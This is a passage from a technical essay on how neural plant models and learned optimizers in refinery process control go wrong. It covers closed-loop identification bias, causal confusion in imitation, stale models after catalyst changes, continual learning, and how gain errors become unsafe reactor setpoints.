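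Disturbances in a refinery last longer than a minute, though. If 90% of each disturbance carries over to the next minute and c is 0.25, the learned gain comes out at about −2.9. (The controller has to be gentler here, because with a one-minute delay and c = 0.5 the loop would not settle.)

The usual fix is to include a *noise model* in the plant model, which describes how disturbances persist, so that their persistence isn't mistaken for an effect of the input. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between the input and the output noise, and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it. In their survey *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), they find that most methods for closed-loop data amount to different ways of parameterizing the plant and the noise.

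Enqvist states that ordinary fitting by prediction error converges to the true plant, even if the engineer doesn't know the controller, when the data are informative and the model is flexible enough to describe both the plant and the noise. In his example, with 10,000 samples from a simple plant under a PI controller, a model of the right size gave a biased estimate when its noise model was simplified and an accurate one when it described the noise fully. A linear regression on 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was also roughly accurate.

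A neural network that predicts the next minute from a long stretch of past measurements resembles that last regression, which is encouraging. A network trained to predict an hour or more ahead, given the moves recorded over that period, has less protection. Suppose the operators cut the inlet temperature at 10:30 because a reactive feed arrived at 10:20. A network predicting from 10:00 can associate the cut with such a feed and predict a hotter outlet. When the optimizer later evaluates a possible cut, the network still predicts a hotter outlet, even though no reactive feed has arrived.

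*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that fitting a model directly to data can fail to recover the true plant, even with infinite data. The method in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) needs a known controller and test signals drawn from a distribution the experimenter designs. A refinery's historical data usually has neither, since operators on several shifts acted as part of the controller.

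Enqvist's first condition, informative data, is just as demanding. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under a fixed proportional controller, many wrong models fit exactly as well as the right one. For instance, suppose the true plant is

next outlet = 0.5 × present outlet + 1 × inlet

and the controller always sets the inlet to −0.25 times the outlet. Each outlet deviation is then a quarter of the previous one, apart from noise. The false model

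next outlet = 0 × present outlet − 1 × inlet

predicts a quarter as well. The two models disagree about whether heating the inlet heats the outlet, and no quantity of such records could decide between them. But if someone retunes the controller to −0.5, the true model predicts an outlet deviation of zero and the false one predicts half the present deviation. Gustavsson and colleagues note that switching between two settings is enough in this case. Real plants do retune their loops from time to time, and operators are inconsistent, so plant history may contain some accidental experiments.

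The better a controller holds the plant steady, the less its records show about the plant. Lippi calls this trade-off the "identifiability trap".

### Models that ignored the heating

Some of the clearest measurements of this problem come from buildings, where a thermostat does the job that controllers do in the refinery. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), an LSTM fitted the training data better than two models with physics built in, but it failed to capture the effect of heating and cooling on the room.

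In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues found the same thing in a three-zone building. Their ordinary networks predicted temperatures accurately, but the predictions depended little on the heating. They suspect that the networks had learned the building's behavior under its existing controller. This is plausible, because if a thermostat keeps a room near 21 °C whatever the weather, a network can predict the temperature well without learning the radiator's effect.

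Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in models of a student office. They changed the heating or cooling input and checked whether the predicted temperature moved the wrong way. An LSTM's errors of this kind increased when they gave it more training data. A room is much simpler than a reactor, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result fits the regression example, in which extra records of the same kind leave the bias unchanged.

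### Policies that copy the wrong thing

Engineers can also train a policy to imitate the setpoints that operators chose, but the policy can then learn the wrong reason for a command. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road.

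"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments that added the previous action to what the policy could see in several standard control tasks and video games. Policies given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better but scored worse when it played. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's past positions had lower prediction error on held-out data than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though with a wide spread).

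*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the habit of repeating the previous action the "copycat problem". Plant records make this habit easy to learn because most of them repeat the previous setpoint. If operators change the inlet setpoint ten times a day, a policy that always repeats the last setpoint will match about 99.3% of one-minute records but miss all ten changes.

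### What the records leave out

Continuous plants aim for steady operation, so a year of records may cover only a few degrees of inlet temperature. Siang and colleagues repeat an old description of such data as "data-rich but information-poor". Linares and Spinner accept that a gain learned from a small amount of data may not generalize, but think it may be good enough for a variable that stays in a small range. In their own demonstration on an exothermic reactor, they trained the network on a simulated year in which the inputs were varied randomly, as in a plant test. The demonstration therefore shows what a network can learn from ideal data, but doesn't show what it would learn from ordinary plant history.

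Even varied records that suit one purpose can be inadequate for another. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data collected under the original PI controllers were poorly suited to fitting a model at the response speeds that mattered for the new controller.

Upsets and restarts are even rarer. Three days of restarting make up 0.8% of a year's one-minute records. If a network's typical error is 1 °C in normal running and 5 °C during the restart, its overall root-mean-square error is only about 1.1 °C, so the restart error has little effect on training and gives an engineer reading the score little reason for concern. Data cleaning can remove even these few records. Siang and colleagues advise discarding points outside the normal operating range, which makes sense for a soft sensor but removes the examples a hazard analyst would most want in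 the training data. They do warn that a crude filter for removing shutdowns can also delete potentially useful upsets.

The upsets that remain can be misleading too. If a bed gets hot enough, the safety system cuts off the heat and the temperature falls. A network trained on the temperatures but not the shutdown signal may learn that very hot beds cool down by themselves.

Operators also act on things the historian never stored, such as a phone call about a change of feed or the look of a flame in the heater. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control room operators, suggests that researchers have made little use of historian data on operators' behavior partly because of the data's original purpose and how plants record it. In the regression example, if the engineer could record d and use it as an input, the fit would recover the gain of 2 with any test movement, however small.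 Without that record, the fit mixes the disturbance's effect with the inlet's.

Catalyst activity is probably the most important variable missing from the hydrotreater's training data. Operators raise the inlet temperature to compensate for catalyst aging, so over two years it climbs by 24 °C while the sulfur hardly changes. A network trained on this history without a measure of activity may learn that inlet temperature has little effect on sulfur.

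Records from several catalyst loads would add variety, but a model trained on them can learn the wrong gain if nothing in the data identifies the load. If the gain is 2 on fresh catalyst and 1 on old, a single straight line fitted to equal amounts of similar test data from each gives a gain of 1.5, which is wrong for both.

*History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation, with an artificial population of neurons as the plant. A network trained across many randomly chosen gains, without the gain as an input, learned a response to its own commands that varied far less than the real one. Its control errors grew steeply as the gain increased. Better prediction could even go with worse control, because the network could lower its average error while its estimate of the response stayed wrong for any particular plant. When the network received the gain as an input,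 lower prediction error did go with better control, and the network beat a well-tuned PI controller at every gain tested. The hydrotreater has no measurement of its gain. Days since the last reload might serve as a rough substitute, but only if the records cover enough reloads for the network to learn how that number relates to the gain.

### Remedies during training

One remedy is to remove inputs that cannot be causes. Linares and Spinner do this by hand when they assemble a plant model from smaller ones. De Haan and colleagues automate it for policies. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, they train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by asking an expert what to do in selected situations, or by running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs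 neither the expert nor the rewards, but the experimenter must be able to choose the system's starting state. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm, its policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

Testing candidate policies on a live hydrotreater is too dangerous because one might overheat it, and a learned simulator might contain the same errors as the policies. Asking experienced operators is more realistic. But removing inputs would not correct the bias in the regression example, because its only input, the inlet temperature, does affect the outlet temperature. Removing a measured disturbance, such as the feed temperature, could make the bias worse.

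Engineers can also force a gain to have the right sign, but its size can still be wrong. In the regression example without test movement, the best-fitting slope that is not negative is 0. The model would no longer predict that heating the inlet cools the outlet, but it would predict no effect, so the optimizer would not treat heating as dangerous. With a test variance of 1, the learned gain of 1.2 has the right sign but is still 40% too low.

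A further step is to build physics into the model's structure. Di Natale and colleagues run two modules side by side and add their outputs. A neural network handles effects that are hard to write down, such as sunlight, while a simple energy balance handles heating, cooling and heat loss. The energy balance has positive coefficients, so more heating always raises the predicted room temperature. Their models were 17–35% more accurate than other physically consistent methods and also outperformed ordinary neural networks. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, hard constraints of this kind eliminated responses in the wrong direction, but badly chosen physical assumptions made the model less accurate and less consistent.

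That caution matters for a reactor, where the heat released grows with temperature and a fixed coefficient would not capture the approach to a runaway. The structure also leaves the size of each coefficient to be estimated from data, and the estimate can still be wrong if the data come from a plant under feedback.

Step tests deal with the cause because an engineer adds and records moves on a schedule unrelated to the disturbances. In the regression example, a test move of 1 °C changes the inlet by 0.5 °C on average, because the controller partly cancels it, and changes the outlet by 1 °C. Dividing the outlet change by the inlet change gives the true gain of 2. Enqvist describes the general version of this method, which works with an unknown controller and with small moves, although small moves need longer records to distinguish their effects from those of the disturbances.

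Testing a plant disrupts its operation and is sometimes dangerous. Siang and colleagues recommend a detailed test plan, agreed with plant staff, that interferes as little as possible with normal operation. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), which used a standard simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, disturbed the purge, a stream that bleeds gas from the plant, because temperature tests on the highly exothermic reactor risked a thermal runaway. A hydrotreater's engineers face the same restriction in measuring the gain they most need to know, which is the gain near the limit. They can test small inlet moves well below the limit, but the gain near it may be larger. The result also applies only to the catalyst in the reactor at the time, so a careful test late in a run would give an accurate gain for a catalyst that will soon be replaced.

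## How does the model go stale after equipment or feed changes?

Even a perfect step test describes the reactor only as it was on the day of the test. If the reactor or its feed changes afterwards, the optimizer may end up with a *stale model*, one that fitted the plant when engineers trained it but no longer does. The plant can change in several ways, and a repair that works for one can be useless for another.

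### Four kinds of change

A measured input can move outside the range in the training records. For example, the refinery buys a new crude oil, and the naphtha reaching the hydrotreater contains more sulfur than any in the historian. A mineral plant has the same problem when the mine reaches harder ore. The instruments measure the new values correctly, so the state belief may be right unless the software clips unfamiliar readings, but the dynamics belief is an extrapolation from the training records.

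The same inputs can also start to produce a different response after the plant gets fresh catalyst, a new heat exchanger or new valve trim (the internal parts that determine how much flow passes at each opening). Every reading still resembles the training data, but the optimizer's model of the plant's dynamics is wrong.

Sometimes a condition that the optimizer has no input for begins to matter. For example, someone may leave open a bypass around the exchanger that warms the feed after maintenance, or another unit may start using an antifoam agent containing silicon, which poisons the hydrotreater's catalyst. The state belief cannot represent either condition, and the gains may be wrong too, because the network learned them without that condition. The categories overlap, because an engineer could also describe fresh catalyst as a change in an unmeasured variable, activity. The practical difference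 is that the plant could fit a position switch to the bypass valve, whereas no instrument measures catalyst activity.

The optimizer can also move an unchanged plant to conditions that the plant's history barely covers. If operators always kept the outlet 10 °C below its limit and the optimizer runs it 2 °C below because that is profitable, the thermometers still give the optimizer a correct state belief, but its dynamics belief so close to the limit is based on very few records.

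Each kind of change can be sudden, gradual or recurring.

| | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs leave the trained range** | A tank of new crude comes into use | Ore gets harder as the mine deepens | Winter cooling water is colder than any in records from one summer |
| **Same inputs, different response** | Fresh catalyst, new valve trim | Exchanger fouling, catalyst ageing | Each catalyst cycle |
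| **A condition without an input matters** | A bypass left open | Silicon building up on the catalyst | An additive that a supplier uses only in winter |
| **The optimizer moves where history is thin** | A price change makes hotter operation profitable | Small steps toward a limit over several weeks | A seasonal product specification |

Ordinary feedback control can compensate for some of these changes. If new trim lets more fuel through the heater's valve, the DCS loop closes the valve a little until the inlet temperature matches its setpoint, and the optimizer's model of the reactor stays accurate. An optimizer that sets valve openings directly doesn't have this protection.

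Supervisory controllers can also use a *bias update*, which adds the latest prediction error to later predictions. Suppose the open bypass makes the heater burn 200 kg of fuel an hour more than the model predicts. The software adds 200 kg an hour to its later predictions, which works reasonably well while the bypass stays as it is. After a catalyst change, the same correction makes the prediction right for the current setpoint but doesn't change the gain, so the prediction for the next move is still wrong. The operators' screens would still show predictions and measurements in agreement. The same problem occurs with an unfamiliar feed or when the optimizer has just moved into new operating conditions, because the bias update corrects the error only at the point the plant has already reached.

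A sudden change in equipment or feed produces a large prediction error but, at first, almost no data from the new condition, while a gradual change produces plenty of data, none of which looks unusual. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural models often take no account of slow drift because the training records may span too short a time, measurement noise may hide the drift's effect, and the drifting quantity is often unmeasured.

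Recurring changes are the easiest to prepare for if the records include earlier occurrences. In *On-line Classification of Coal Combustion Quality Using Nonlinear SVM*, Tuttle, Blackburn and Powell used a classifier at a coal-fired power plant to recognize the quality of the coal being burned, and its output determined which neural model the optimizer searched. A refinery could similarly keep separate models for summer and winter. Catalyst changes are harder to prepare for because each load lasts two to five years, so records of four loads would take at least eight years to collect.

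### What recent data can reveal

A network with fixed weights can still respond differently when the plant changes, because its predictions also depend on recent measurements, such as the one to two hours of data that Imubit's simulator uses. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (2022) builds a controller on this principle. A recurrent network turns recent process data into a set of numbers describing the process it is connected to, and the policy adjusts accordingly. Training covers a family of processes and is meant to make the controller adapt to each one rather than behave the same way on all of them.

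This can work only if the recent data differ between the plants in question. Suppose the outlet's deviation from normal follows

outlet = gain × inlet + offset.

On old catalyst, the gain is 1 and the offset is 4 °C. On fresh catalyst, treating a milder feed, the gain is 2 and the offset is 2 °C. While the inlet stays 2 °C above normal, both outlets stay 6 °C above normal, so two hours of records from one reactor are identical to two hours from the other. A network of any size gives the same output for the same input, so it makes the same forecast for both. If the optimizer now raises the inlet to 5 °C above normal, the outlet rises to 9 °C above normal on old catalyst and 12 °C above normal on fresh, so the forecast will be wrong by at least 1.5 °C for one of them.

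The training records determine which reactor gets the larger error. If 90% of the similar stretches in the records came from old catalyst, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 9.3 °C. That is 0.3 °C too high for old catalyst and 2.7 °C too low for fresh.

The reactors become distinguishable once the inlet moves, and larger moves help more. If the outlet responds at once and the noise in each reading is independent of the last, the uncertainty (standard error) in a gain estimated from a window of data is about

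noise ÷ (spread of the inlet × √number of readings).

With noise of 0.5 °C and an inlet temperature that varies by about 0.1 °C, two hours of one-minute readings leave an uncertainty of 0.46 in the estimated gain, which makes it barely possible to tell a gain of 1 from a gain of 2. Raising the inlet temperature by 2 °C halfway through increases its spread to 1 °C and reduces the uncertainty to 0.05. Records without deliberate changes are even less informative than the formula implies, because real disturbances persist and the plant's controllers react to them.

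A network can sometimes infer the gain indirectly from the temperature rise across the bed, because fresh catalyst usually releases more heat at a given inlet temperature. But a network trained on records from a single catalyst load could not have learned how that rise relates to the gain, and a reactive feed on old catalyst can produce the same rise. Slow ageing doesn't show up as a trend in a two-hour window, because a required temperature that climbs by 1 °C a month climbs by only about 0.003 °C in that time.

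Simulation can supply the variety that one plant's history lacks. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes agents that train on a wide range of simulated processes and can then quickly tune a controller for a new one. An earlier survey, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), describes the approach as appealing because many industrial systems share a known structure, but calls the algorithms "not yet practical". Even a well-trained network of this kind can't distinguish the two reactors in the example until somebody moves the inlet.

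### Tests on changed plants

In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) tested a neural optimizer under both a sudden and a gradual change. Their simulated plant separates methane from carbon dioxide. A bed of solid sorbent holds the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure, in a cycle that repeats every few minutes. A neural network predicts purity, recovery and energy use from the cycle settings, and a search program picks the best settings, much as in oPRO.ai's design. The network does not take feed composition or sorbent capacity as inputs.

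The optimizer worked well when nothing had changed. Across five objectives, the network's predictions of purity and recovery were off by at most 1.7 percentage points. Its training data were far better than ordinary plant history, because Rebello and colleagues had deliberately spread the 8,613 operating points across the whole range of settings.

They then raised the carbon dioxide in the feed from 40% to 50%. The network kept predicting a methane purity of 92.3%. The actual purity fell below the required 90% within two cycles and had reached 76.95% by the time the software signaled the need for retraining, 21 cycles (about four and a half hours) after the change. Running the search again would have returned the same settings, because none of the network's inputs had changed.

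To repair the model, Rebello and colleagues ran 45 trials at the new composition with randomly varied settings and retrained the network on the 43 that settled. On held-out samples, its average error in methane purity fell from 9.3 points to 0.9. The new settings brought purity back to 90.3%, against a prediction of 92.2%. The optimizer had been aiming two points above the requirement, and the remaining error used up almost all of that margin. The repair would be slow on a real unit. If each trial took about 18 cycles to settle, roughly as long as the optimizer's own moves took, 45 trials in a row would occupy the plant for a week.

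Their ageing test is the closest match to the hydrotreater's ageing catalyst. The sorbent gradually lost half its capacity. With the settings unchanged, purity fell by 0.9 points over the first 15% of capacity lost, by 2.1 points over the next 20% and by 6.4 points over the last 15%. An engineer who extrapolated from the early months of such a decline would badly underestimate the later drop in purity.

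When retraining began, the sorbent still had 85% of its capacity. Rebello and colleagues compared two sets of new data:

| Retraining data | Predicted purity | Actual purity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the whole remaining range of capacity | 95.35% | 88.56% |
| Samples only from the final capacity | 93.28% | 92.64% |

In the mixed samples, similar settings led to different results depending on the sorbent's age, and a network without age as an input can only fit a compromise between them. Purity fell short of the requirement for the last 44 cycles, although the optimizer's target was more than four points above it. The usual check on held-out samples did not reveal the problem. The two retrained networks had nearly the same purity error, 0.57 and 0.51 points, because each network's held-out samples came from the same mixture as its training data.

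The successful repair used samples from a sorbent at 50% of its capacity while the plant's sorbent was still at 85%. Engineers can't collect those data from a real plant in advance. They would need a simulator that already described the aged sorbent correctly, and they would need to know how far the sorbent would age.

The study also shows an optimizer moving into a region with little training data. Rebello and colleagues had generated 11,000 training samples and kept only those that settled into a steady cycle. In the feed test, before the composition changed, the optimizer chose settings with heavy recycling at which the plant did not settle. Carbon dioxide recovery alternated by 3 points from one cycle to the next. The network predicts only steady results and could not represent this, so the researchers added an explicit limit on recycling to keep the optimizer away from such settings.

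Learned policies have also been tested on simulated processes that changed. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated process control problems, includes a stirred tank reactor. When the inlet temperature stepped from 350 to 363 K, a disturbance like those in training, two learned policies held the reactor some way off its setpoint. When the step went to 375 K, outside the training range, one of them (trained by a method called SAC) reacted too aggressively and caused a large spike in reactor temperature. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), the experimenters suddenly doubled the gain of a simulated process. The learned policy was "no longer valid", and the controller began learning a new one by trial and error on the same process, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real hydrotreater.

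Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on a simulated reactor with a volume of 7.08 cubic meters, then fine-tuned it on one of 6.90 cubic meters. The fine-tuned policy did better than one trained from scratch on the second reactor, and they conclude that online fine-tuning can be safe. However, the two volumes differ by only 2.5%, and they didn't compare the fine-tuned policy with the original left unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a stale policy does or how large a change fine-tuning can handle.

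Engineers can also make the policy less dependent on what it learned. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built a PID controller into the policy network and found that this made the policy more robust to unobserved disturbances, again on a simulated stirred tank. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes stress tests before a policy goes into service. One of its test plants is the Tennessee Eastman process, with 21 standard disturbances, noisy sensors and sticking valves. Each run covers two days, in 960 three-minute steps, which is long enough for a sudden fault but much too short for catalyst ageing at its normal pace.

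### Models that keep learning

Trade literature offers continuous learning as the solution to stale models. In the catalysis issue of PTQ (2026), Tan criticizes conventional controllers because engineers refresh their linear models only every few weeks or months, and says that Imubit replaces them with models that learn continuously. Later in the article, under the heading "Continuous learning", Tan says that Imubit's models are "retrained periodically" to take in new data, catalyst batches and equipment changes. This could mean an interval no shorter than the one Tan criticizes.

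The window of recent measurements moves forward continuously, but the weights, which hold most of the model of the plant's dynamics, change only when somebody retrains the network. Tan's claim that the controller keeps reassessing the state of the catalyst could be true without any retraining.

The article reports that at one site the policy ran a reactor harder early in the catalyst's life and more gently later, raising total yield over that life by about 1.9%. The figure is the company's own and measures yield, which can rise over a year even if a plant's model predicts poorly in the first week after a reload.

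A restart at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is documented in a little more detail. A policy trained in a simulator sets two valves on a distillation column there. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the policy ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and a new version of the controller started work in April. Yokogawa had modified it using information about the first version's behavior and data analyses from the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials. So people prepared the new model and installed it at the restart. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year.

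The plant's staff say that if the controller works poorly, they can stop it and return to ordinary DCS operation, and if a new model works poorly, they can go back to the previous one. Going back is less useful after a catalyst change, because the previous model was made for the old catalyst.

In the 1990s, neural optimizers at coal-fired power stations learned from plant data how the distribution of air and fuel in a boiler affects its nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions. Roland (1998), of the supplier Pegasus Technologies, describes a system that had advised operators on 11 boilers and controlled combustion in closed loop at several sites. Coal quality, slag deposits and equipment condition changed constantly, so the network retrained online to account for wear, maintenance and new fuel. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems later reported that the system was in use at more than 25 sites,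 most of them in closed loop.

Suppliers can use the word "adaptive" loosely. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* describes the core of GNOCIS, a rival system, as an adaptive neural network model. Yet when a successor, GNOCIS Plus, came out, Modern Power Systems presented automatic retraining as its biggest advantage over the original. The magazine explained that emissions drift with the condition of the plant, so the best settings at one time may not be the best over a longer period.

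A more recent coal boiler project, which ran from 2019 to 2023, combined recurrent networks with controls that constantly adjusted their prediction parameters to the boiler's behavior. *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, the developers' final report, states that NOx emission rates fell by more than 10% beyond what static optimization achieved. This is the closest result here to a field measurement of adaptation, but the project also installed new sensors and new networks, so updating may not account for the whole reduction.

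For all these plants, the published results come from the developer or its customer, and the main figures are for yield, energy or emissions. A test of the claim would compare the model's predicted responses with the plant's actual ones, before and after a known equipment change, with and without retraining. Rebello and colleagues ran a similar test, but only in simulation and with deliberate trials. A somewhat stale combustion model in a boiler usually raises emissions or wastes more fuel, whereas a stale hydrotreater model can overheat a reactor.

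### Updating after every measurement

Hammond and colleagues tested a method that updates a network continuously, adjusting the weights after each new measurement in proportion to the prediction error. It can change only the few weights that contribute most to the error, which saves computing time and preserves most of what the network has learned. They compared this method with fine-tuning, which starts only when the error crosses a threshold and then trains the network on a stretch of recent data.

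Hammond and colleagues steadily raised one reaction rate in a simulated reactor by about 65% over 36 hours, and continuous updating predicted more accurately than fine-tuning. They also tried both methods on data from Kumar and Flores-Cerrillo, who had simulated five process changes in a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Two of the changes, a higher pressure drop and a leaking valve, made the uncorrected model's error 10 to 100 times larger than the other three did. On these changes, fine-tuning did about as well as continuous updating, and better for the pressure drop. Hammond and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the changes, which came abruptly and then held steady.

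They scored each model on how well it predicted the plant's measurements, and no optimizer acted on the predictions. A model with the wrong gain can still score well on that test, and updating can make a correct gain wrong. In the earlier example of the reactor on old catalyst, the offset is 4 °C and the gain is 1. The inlet is 2 °C above normal, so the model predicts that the outlet will be 6 °C above normal. Then a reactive feed arrives, and the outlet reads 9 °C above normal. The catalyst hasn't changed, so the correct repair is to add 3 °C to the offset.

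A gradient update changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the prediction, which here is 1 for the offset and 2 for the gain. To make the prediction match the reading, it adds 0.6 to the offset and 1.2 to the gain, which raises the gain from 1 to 2.2. If the inlet had been 2 °C below normal, the same feed would have pushed the gain down to −0.2, and the model would predict that heating the inlet cools the outlet. A bias update changes only the offset, so it would have handled this feed correctly but would fail after a catalyst change, and a single reading isn't enough to tell which update is needed.

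Updating the model can also hide a faulty sensor. Hammond and colleagues show their cracker model adapting to one, and say that updating must be combined with fault detection and data validation. If a thermometer on the hydrotreater began to read low, the model would learn to predict the low readings, and the gap between predicted and measured temperatures that might have alerted an engineer would disappear.

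Waiting a few days for more data brings other problems. Three days of one-minute records after a restart make 4,320 rows, but controllers and operators react to every disturbance during that time, which biases the data. If the refinery follows Miller's advice, those days include only small temperature steps and no cracked feed. Cracked feed may then arrive on the fourth day and release much more heat. A model retrained on the first three days would have no data on fresh catalyst with cracked feed, the feed that makes fresh catalyst most dangerous.

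Engineers could include the past year's records when they retrain, but then more than 99% of the records describe the old catalyst, and a network with no input for the catalyst's age can only fit a compromise between the old and new catalyst, as Rebello's network did. If they train only on the new records, they run into *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier knowledge rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. A few weeks of updates during calm operation could erase what the network had learned about a compressor failure two years ago.

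Some methods protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested a standard one, elastic weight consolidation. It reduced forgetting, but the agent still lost performance on earlier tasks, and adjusting the method's settings made little difference. Mixing old examples with new ones works better. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that a network trained on two tasks in alternation can learn both, so the forgetting does not come from a lack of capacity.

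For the hydrotreater, though, someone has to decide which parts of the old records still apply. The records of the compressor failure show how fast the hydrogen flow drops, which is still correct after the reload. They also show how quickly the bed heated up on the old catalyst, so replaying them would teach the network the old heating rate too.

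## How does an error in the model become an unsafe setpoint?

Suppose the refinery restarts the hydrotreater on fresh catalyst and leaves the old model in the optimizer. In this example, with illustrative numbers, the hottest point in the bed is at 380 °C and its limit is 400 °C. A hotter reactor lets the refinery treat cheaper feed, so the most profitable setpoint brings the hottest point exactly to its limit. The optimizer learned from the aged catalyst that each extra degree at the inlet adds 1.5 °C at the hottest point. Fresh catalyst is more active, so each degree now adds 2.4 °C.

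The optimizer has 20 °C to spare, so it raises the inlet setpoint by 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13.3 °C. The DCS correctly heats the feed to match. The peak rises by 2.4 × 13.3 = 32 °C and reaches 412 °C. The thermometers are all accurate, and the optimizer's calculation is correct except that it uses the wrong gain.

### Corrections after each move

A bias update repairs part of this error. The model predicted 400 °C and the reading is 412 °C, so the software adds 12 °C to its later predictions. To cool the peak by 12 °C, it lowers the inlet by 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 °C. The peak falls by 19.2 °C, to 392.8 °C. The next move takes it to 404.3 °C. Each move multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by

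1 − (true gain ÷ believed gain) = 1 − (2.4 ÷ 1.5) = −0.6.

The minus sign means the peak crosses the limit with every move, and the swings shrink because 0.6 is less than 1. As with the integral-only furnace loop, the swings grow if the true gain is more than twice the model's gain.

Engineers can make the optimizer more conservative by limiting it to a fraction f of each calculated move. The multiplier then becomes 1 − f × (true gain ÷ believed gain), which is 0.2 in this example when f is 0.5. They can also cap the size of each move, as Linares and Spinner do, or apply only part of each bias correction.

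| How the optimizer moves | True gain | Peak after moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Full moves | 2.4 | 412.0, 392.8, 404.3, 397.4 |
| Half of each move | 2.4 | 396.0, 399.2, 399.8, 400.0 |
| At most 2 °C at the inlet per move | 2.4 | 384.8, 389.6, 394.4, 399.2 |
| Full moves, half of each bias correction | 2.4 | 412.0, 402.4, 400.5, 400.1 |
| Full moves | 3.3 | 424.0, 371.2, 434.6, 358.5 |

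Capping each move at 2 °C works well here. The peak can overshoot by at most 2 × (2.4 − 1.5) = 1.8 °C, because the software corrects its bias before the next move. Smoothing the bias correction helps much less, because it does not change the first move and then leaves the peak above its limit for longer.

Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2007), in *Real-Time Optimization of Continuous Processes via Constraints Adaptation*, analyze the version that smooths the correction:

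new correction = (1 − b) × old correction + b × (measured value − predicted value),

where b is between 0 and 1. They prove that if the scheme settles, the plant ends up within its real limits, even if the model is badly wrong. They also point out that the plant may break those limits on the way. Their simulations therefore begin with a deliberately pessimistic correction. If the hydrotreater's optimizer started by assuming that the peak would be 15 °C hotter than the model predicts, with b at one half, the first three peaks would be 388.0, 397.6 and 399.5 °C.

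In the simulated reactor that Marchetti and colleagues use to study convergence, the correction came within the measurement noise after two cycles. But the model in that test overestimated the heat from the reaction, so its errors were on the safe side. Fresh catalyst causes the model to underestimate the heat, which is an error on the unsafe side.

If the learned gain has the wrong sign, smaller moves slow the rise in peak temperature but don't stop it. Suppose the optimizer has learned a gain of −1.5, and the peak is 5 °C above its limit. To cool the peak, the optimizer raises the inlet temperature by 3.3 °C, which leaves the peak 13 °C above the limit. If it takes only a tenth of each calculated move, the excess grows from 5 °C to 5.8, 6.7 and then 7.8 °C, because any fraction multiplies the excess by more than 1 at each move.

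These figures assume that the reactor settles between moves, that its response is linear, that nothing else changes and that a thermometer measures the true peak. Marchetti and colleagues warn that their scheme must wait for steady state. If the peak had completed only half of its first rise when the software next read the thermometer, the reading would be 396 °C. The steady-state model had predicted 400 °C, so the software would treat the reactor as running cooler than expected and raise the inlet again, by 2.7 °C. The peak would then rise towards 418 °C.

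With a model that predicts the delay, the optimizer could compare the 390 °C predicted for the halfway point with the measured 396 °C and start cooling before the peak reached its limit. An LSTM optimizer that repeats its search every few minutes could do this, provided it has learned the delay correctly.

The linear assumption makes the optimizer look safer than it is, though. In an exothermic reactor the gain usually grows as the bed gets hotter, so the real peak could pass 412 °C, and lowering the inlet temperature might come too late to stop a runaway.

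### Why a search finds the model's errors

The optimizer described so far has one gain and one obvious move. A real optimizer compares many candidate setpoints and tends to choose those whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose 100 candidates would each earn the refinery $1,000 an hour. The model's estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $50. The optimizer picks the highest estimate, which on average will be about $1,125, or $125 too high. The expected overestimate is $77 with 10 candidates and $162 with 1,000, so a more thorough search produces a larger error even though the model is no worse. In a real network, neighboring candidates share much of their error, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

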